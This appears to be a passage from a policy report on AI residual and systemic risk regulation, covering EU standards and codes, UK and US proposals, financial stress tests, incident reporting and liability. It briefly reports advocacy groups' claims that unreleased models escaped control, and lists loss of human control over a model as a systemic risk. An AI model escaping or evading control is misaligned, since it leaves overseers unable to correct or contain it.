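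That could still improve the decision. The draft's contents include separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall one, and make management responsible for a policy on how to set them. An inspector could then ask a provider to show and explain its criteria, which is harder if the provider has only an unwritten feeling that its product is safe enough. Following Guide 51, the draft defines acceptable risk as risk accepted "based on the current values of society". A provider is not an obvious judge of those values, so the draft describes consulting affected people as useful and mentions that advocacy groups or independent experts can represent them.

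The draft European standard went out for comment to national standards bodies in May 2026. It may change before publication, which is planned for 30 March 2027. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

### Harms to rights

The British limits for yearly risk of death have no counterpart for discrimination or loss of privacy. *AI Risk Management* counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no loss and never notices. For example, covert surveillance interferes with privacy whether or not its target finds out. A provider that measures harm by counting complaints would miss such cases.

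The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows people to limit under certain conditions. This distinction is hard to reconcile with calculating risk as probability times severity. Suppose a recruitment tool marks down applicants with career gaps and so rejects more women than men. Under EU equality law, the employer must show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A small difference in rejection rates may make discrimination harder to prove, but the employer can't justify the rule by pointing to the money it saves or the many applicants it treats fairly.

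Absolute rights pose another difficulty because no test can show that the chance of a violation is zero. A workable criterion would probably have to concern the provider's conduct, such as which uses it blocks and how it responds to a reported violation. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with rights. Some legal scholars propose cost–benefit calculations for measurable harms and qualitative safeguards for rights. This seems sensible, though someone still has to decide which harms to include in the calculations.

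### What applies in December 2026

For now, Article 9 doesn't bind providers at all. Its duties would have started to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

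According to the regulation, the main reasons are late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Machinery moves to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type of system, so if a provider sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting Article 9. The exemption may matter less for software that providers often redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

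A rule about residual risk in the same regulation has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation lists runtime prompt guardrails, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards.

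According to the regulation's introductory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A filter can therefore miss some attempts without making the system illegal. The legislature specified the harm to prevent but not a maximum miss rate, so providers and authorities have to work out what "sufficiently" means.

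### The EU code for the most capable models

Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had separate duties since August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet them. Signatories can rely on the code to show compliance, but it does not give them a legal presumption of it. Independent experts, including Bengio and Ziosi, whose reviews of AI risk appear in earlier sections, led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that this chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe.

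Signatories must set their own acceptance criteria and may go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, individually and together. For the main risks, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

Developers must also add a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60% on a test of hacking skills needs stronger safeguards. A new model scores 55%, but on past models, better prompting after release raised scores by up to ten points. With a ten-point margin, the developer has to treat the new model as if it had reached 60%. The margin should cover weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that people bypass. The developer chooses its size, so two companies could reach different decisions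 about equally dangerous models.

The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

METR's template for company safety policies, based on the code's third draft, lists the same four as known unacceptable risks. None of them is a gradual harm from ordinary use, although manipulation comes close.

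Besides the four named risks, signatories have to look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include public mental health and discrimination, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users could identify loneliness as a systemic risk of its chatbot. Developers have more freedom in setting criteria for these other risks than for the four named ones.

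The more serious limit, which also affects Anthropic's estimates of marginal risk, is that each developer judges only its own model and might find its share of a widespread harm acceptable. The code's assessment of overall risk wouldn't correct this, because it combines the different risks of one model, not the same risk across many models.

### Documenting risk and defining harm

The voluntary US AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, concentrates on disclosure. It asks organisations to document the residual risks to a system's buyers and users. It explicitly lets each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable, but advises stopping development or deployment when risks are unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring.

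Documenting the remaining risk can lead to better decisions even without a limit on it. A business buying the invoice agent could read that 3.7% of fraudulent payments get past both controls and choose a lower spending cap or another product. But someone rejected by recruitment software didn't buy it and usually doesn't use it, so they can't decline the risk after reading about it.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The committee identifies ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

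Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers cooperate voluntarily and the institute is not a regulator. If its assessment of a model differs from the company's, nothing guarantees that the company will act. Giving officials the power to halt deployment would change that, but without agreed risk thresholds, they would have to argue about what is acceptable each time they used it.

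The committee also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The wording would determine how demanding this duty is. Britain's general duty on employers applies only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is the basis of ALARP. A similar qualification would let AI developers leave some risks in place, while an absolute duty would make them answerable for harm that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Either version would be difficult to enforce, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

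## Measures for risks that no single developer controls

A company can keep its own residual risk low and still add to a danger that it shares with its competitors. Suppose ten banks each use a different AI supplier to check payments for fraud, and a popular new supplier offers the same service for €3 million a year less. The new supplier is also more reliable, so a bank that switches will have fewer outages. But when this supplier does fail, all its customers fail together, and a shopper whose card stops working can't simply use another bank's card. Suppose each switch adds €5 million a year to the expected cost of joint failures, spread evenly over the ten banks:

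one bank switches: it saves €3 million and bears €0.5 million of the added cost, so it gains €2.5 million

all ten switch: each saves €3 million and bears €5 million, so each loses €2 million

Each bank gains by switching, whatever the others do, so all ten switch and end up worse off. They could avoid this by agreeing that some of them will stay with other suppliers. But if half the cost fell on shops and customers instead, each bank would bear only €2.5 million and would still gain overall. The ten banks together would gain €5 million a year while the public lost €25 million, so the banks would have no reason to make such an agreement.

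Every bank in this example could truthfully report that its own outages had become rarer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises AI rules for asking each company to reduce the hazards of its own component without checking whether total harm falls. It compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, when the government built a $14.5 billion flood control system although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends that policymakers first map everything that contributes to a harm, and not leave systemic risks to the companies that deploy AI.

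### Testing many firms at once

Financial supervisors are already responsible for protecting a whole system. The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that his most immediate concern about the most capable AI models was their effect on cyberattacks (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* quotes the letter's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Firms should also be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines.

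A joint stress test runs many firms through the same scenario to check whether their plans work together. Suppose ten banks all plan to switch to the same backup supplier if their main one fails, but the backup has room for only three. Each plan would pass if tested alone, so only a joint test would reveal the problem.

The Board can only coordinate, so national authorities have to impose such tests. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asks whether key firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services in an emergency. Ukraine launched a programme of this sort in 2022.

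Breeden also raises the idea of a kill switch that would stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash. This would be a runtime control, but it would act on the market instead of one firm's agents, so it could respond to a pattern that no single firm's monitor detects. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out what makes trading agents copy each other.

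Most evidence that firms depend on the same suppliers comes from ordinary failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted services in several countries. The Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a more recent Google Cloud failure in London that interrupted card payments and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut and affected several other institutions. These cases show how far one supplier's fault can spread, but not how often AI will cause such a fault or how much a stress test would help.

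Supervisors also need power over the suppliers. Britain passed a law for this in 2023, but the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and by January 2026 it had not named any. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) says MPs criticised this delay and the absence of AI-specific stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened. Breeden said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, though this could change quickly.

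In July, the UK Treasury named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as providers of critical services to finance. The government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that regulators can now make and enforce rules for those services, but not for the rest of the companies' business. According to Verdict, the companies must run resilience tests and report major incidents. The Treasury did not name OpenAI or Anthropic.

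Stress tests cover only the scenarios that supervisors think of. A more basic problem is that most fields have no equivalent of a financial supervisor. For instance, no authority routinely tests different employers' recruitment software on the same applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act extends supervision somewhat by requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and children. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because the AI Act ties the term to the most advanced models. A less advanced model can still do widespread harm if enough institutions depend on it.

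### Different suppliers and their cost in accuracy

Any company can use more than one AI supplier, a government can split its contracts among several, and a supervisor can require a separate backup. Using multiple suppliers works best against outages, because a second supplier's servers will often still be running when the first supplier's fail. The firm still has to check what infrastructure each service depends on, since two AI services with different names may run on the same cloud.

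A second supplier does less to prevent shared mistakes. In the earlier measurements, switching to a model from another family reduced them only slightly.

Diversity can also mean using a worse model. Suppose two hospitals both read scans with the best available model, which misses 4% of tumours. If one hospital switches to a model that misses 6%, the average miss rate across the two hospitals rises to 5%. But patients who get a second opinion from the other hospital are now safer. If the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.3, both models miss 1.6% of tumours, compared with the 4% that both hospitals missed when they shared a model.

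In this invented example, diversity reduces the total number of missed tumours only if more than about 30% of patients get a second opinion. A regulator would need real figures like these to decide whether to require diversity, and very few seem to exist. A hospital can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by using the best model every day and keeping a different one ready for outages, but this does not protect its patients from shared mistakes on ordinary days.

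### Reporting and sharing incidents

Suppose an AI system for prescriptions makes two odd errors a month at each of 20 hospitals. Each hospital might blame its errors on bad luck, but a shared record would show 40 similar errors a month and make the common cause much easier to find.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments separate three activities. Companies would have to report defined critical incidents and work with others to contain them, and they would be able to share information about near misses and warning signs with some legal protection. The protection matters because a company that shares information about a near miss gives regulators, competitors and possibly claimants evidence against itself.

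California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that include incident reporting for the most capable models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The penalties are small for the companies that develop these models. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the states' caps on total liability at between $1 million and $3 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation per day in a federal draft from June 2026. Under that draft, a single 30-day violation could cost $30 million. Under the state laws, a developer might well prefer paying a $3 million penalty to publishing an embarrassing failure.

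Leading developers have also made voluntary commitments to be more open. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups called these commitments a step forward but argued that they extend only as far as companies allow. The groups wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

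Efforts to combat child sexual abuse material online provide some evidence that sharing can work. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, organisations with different expertise coordinate their work and use shared infrastructure that lowers costs for all of them. However, those organisations mostly agree on what they are looking for. A reporting duty would also miss gradual harms such as growing loneliness, and too many reports could overload the people reading them, as happened to the maintainers of curl.

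### Limits on release and pace

A developer that delays a model to give others time to prepare may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A legal limit on all developers removes much of this disadvantage, at least within one country. Only a government can impose one, and by December 2026 members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

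| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent organisations | no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | independent organisations | approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside the companies | binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None has become law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with backers from both parties.

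The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing them. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

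A slower pace would help most with harms caused by people having too little time to adapt. For example, software maintainers would have longer to fix flaws before attackers got equally capable models. Breeden cites an estimate that openly available models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so restricting who can use a new closed model might give maintainers about that much time. But even a very slow pace would not stop different employers from rejecting the same applicants or pupils from handing in similar essays.

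No country has tried a legal limit on the growth of AI capabilities, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work. The main practical objection is that regulators don't know how to measure that growth. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a federal proposal for relying on metrics for self-improvement and loss of control that did not yet exist. A limit on computing power would be easier to check. But Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so a limit on computing power for that training would miss much of the progress.

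Timing is another weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Breeden cites estimates that, by 2024, the length of software tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly 23-fold before the main rules applied.

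Opponents also worry that limits on American companies would help China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration's policy documents, up to March 2026, treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle in the AI race with China. The administration has since changed course, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would largely turn the administration's current practice into law. Microsoft, which is in the same race, now supports mandatory government testing before release and graduated limits on autonomous AI research. This fits the incentive problem, because a company may want a rule that also binds its competitors even if it wouldn't adopt the rule alone. It may also benefit if smaller competitors find the rule harder to meet.

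### Liability and insurance

Courts can change incentives by making companies pay for the harm they cause to others. In the opening example, a bank that had to pay the full €5 million for its effect on joint failures would not switch suppliers to save €3 million. In comments on a California policy report, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold argue that liability suits uncertain conditions well (LawAI, 2025). A court judges a case after the harm, so a legislature doesn't have to know in advance which precautions are best. They also warn against "safe harbors", rules that protect companies from claims if they follow prescribed practices, because those practices might turn out to be wrong.

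Causation is hard to establish for structural harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If ten banks depend on one supplier and an outage there takes them all down, each bank could say that shops would have been in trouble anyway because the other nine had failed too. A court might hold the supplier responsible for the outage, but that would not address the banks' shared dependence on it.

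Courts have sometimes relaxed the usual test for causation. In a 1980 case about DES, a drug that many companies had made, California's Supreme Court let a claimant who could not identify the manufacturer seek damages from several of them in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule could apply if several chatbots gave people the same dangerous advice and nobody could prove which one a victim had used. It would not help someone whose loneliness might have nothing to do with chatbots, because they can't show that AI caused the harm at all.

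The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could simplify a claim after an agent breaks into another company's system, but the claimant would still have to trace the harm to a particular model. Breeden notes that regulators and industry have also yet to work out who pays when an agent makes a mistaken or fraudulent purchase.

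Insurance can make sure that money is available for victims, and Weil and Arnold see it as a complement to liability. It works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €1 million because of an AI error. The insurer expects to pay €10 million a year, and if the errors are independent, its annual payments will exceed €20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use one model and fail together, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion about once a century. A private insurer might refuse to cover that, or charge much more to hold enough money in reserve.

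### Public capacity to absorb harm

Governments can also reduce the damage from a failure without deciding who caused it. Deposit insurance lets customers get their money back when a bank fails, and Breeden asks whether they need similar protection when a cyberattack stops a bank from working. Microsoft recommends strengthening critical open-source software and fixing flaws faster. Money to pay more people would help overloaded maintainers, regardless of which company's models found the flaws.

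The best argument for such measures is that they also help with ordinary failures. A bank that can rebuild its systems from empty machines is better prepared for both a bad software update and an AI-assisted attack. The main objection is that taxpayers may pay for risks that companies profit from. Governments could recover some of the cost through a levy on AI companies, much as banks usually pay for deposit insurance, but would have to decide how much each company adds to the risk.

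### Acting while the evidence is thin

Critics argue that many of these measures are premature. There is little evidence of large structural harm so far, and even the most urgent warnings concern events that have mostly not happened. The Record notes that no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed software flaws had appeared when Bailey wrote. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay reports the view that rules on models slow research, weaken competition and hold back useful products while preventing little harm. The essay finds many of these criticisms compelling, at least for rules that focus on models instead of how people use them.

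There is also little evidence about which measures work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* collects 2,206 proposed measures from 47 documents, about half of them published in 2025. It classifies each measure by who would carry it out, when, and against which risk, but doesn't record whether the measure is used or effective. Sorting measures by who carries them out also can't show how many act on the wider system, because a single developer can help the whole industry, for example by warning competitors about a flaw. The collection excludes documents about a single sector, so it probably leaves out much of the work of financial supervisors.

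The usual reply to the critics is that some harms would be hard to reverse. Hacker and colleagues include possible irreversibility among their four criteria for systemic risk. The Record describes a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data of financial institutions. Restoring the systems could take years, and large numbers of people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money. A government that waited for proof of this risk would act only after such an attack had happened.

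This reply applies to some harms better than others. An employer can replace recruitment software that rejects good applicants, but a rejected applicant may never recover the lost years of work. Laws can be hard to reverse too. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress quickly overrides state AI laws but takes years to build the tests that a federal system needs, neither level of government will provide protection in the meantime. The three December proposals would at least leave stronger state laws in place.

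Recovery drills and joint stress tests seem justified on present evidence, because they cost relatively little and would be useful even if AI caused no outages. A limit on the growth of capabilities needs a stronger case, because it would delay not only dangerous systems but also useful ones, including medical systems that might save lives. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how likely severe harm is without the limit.
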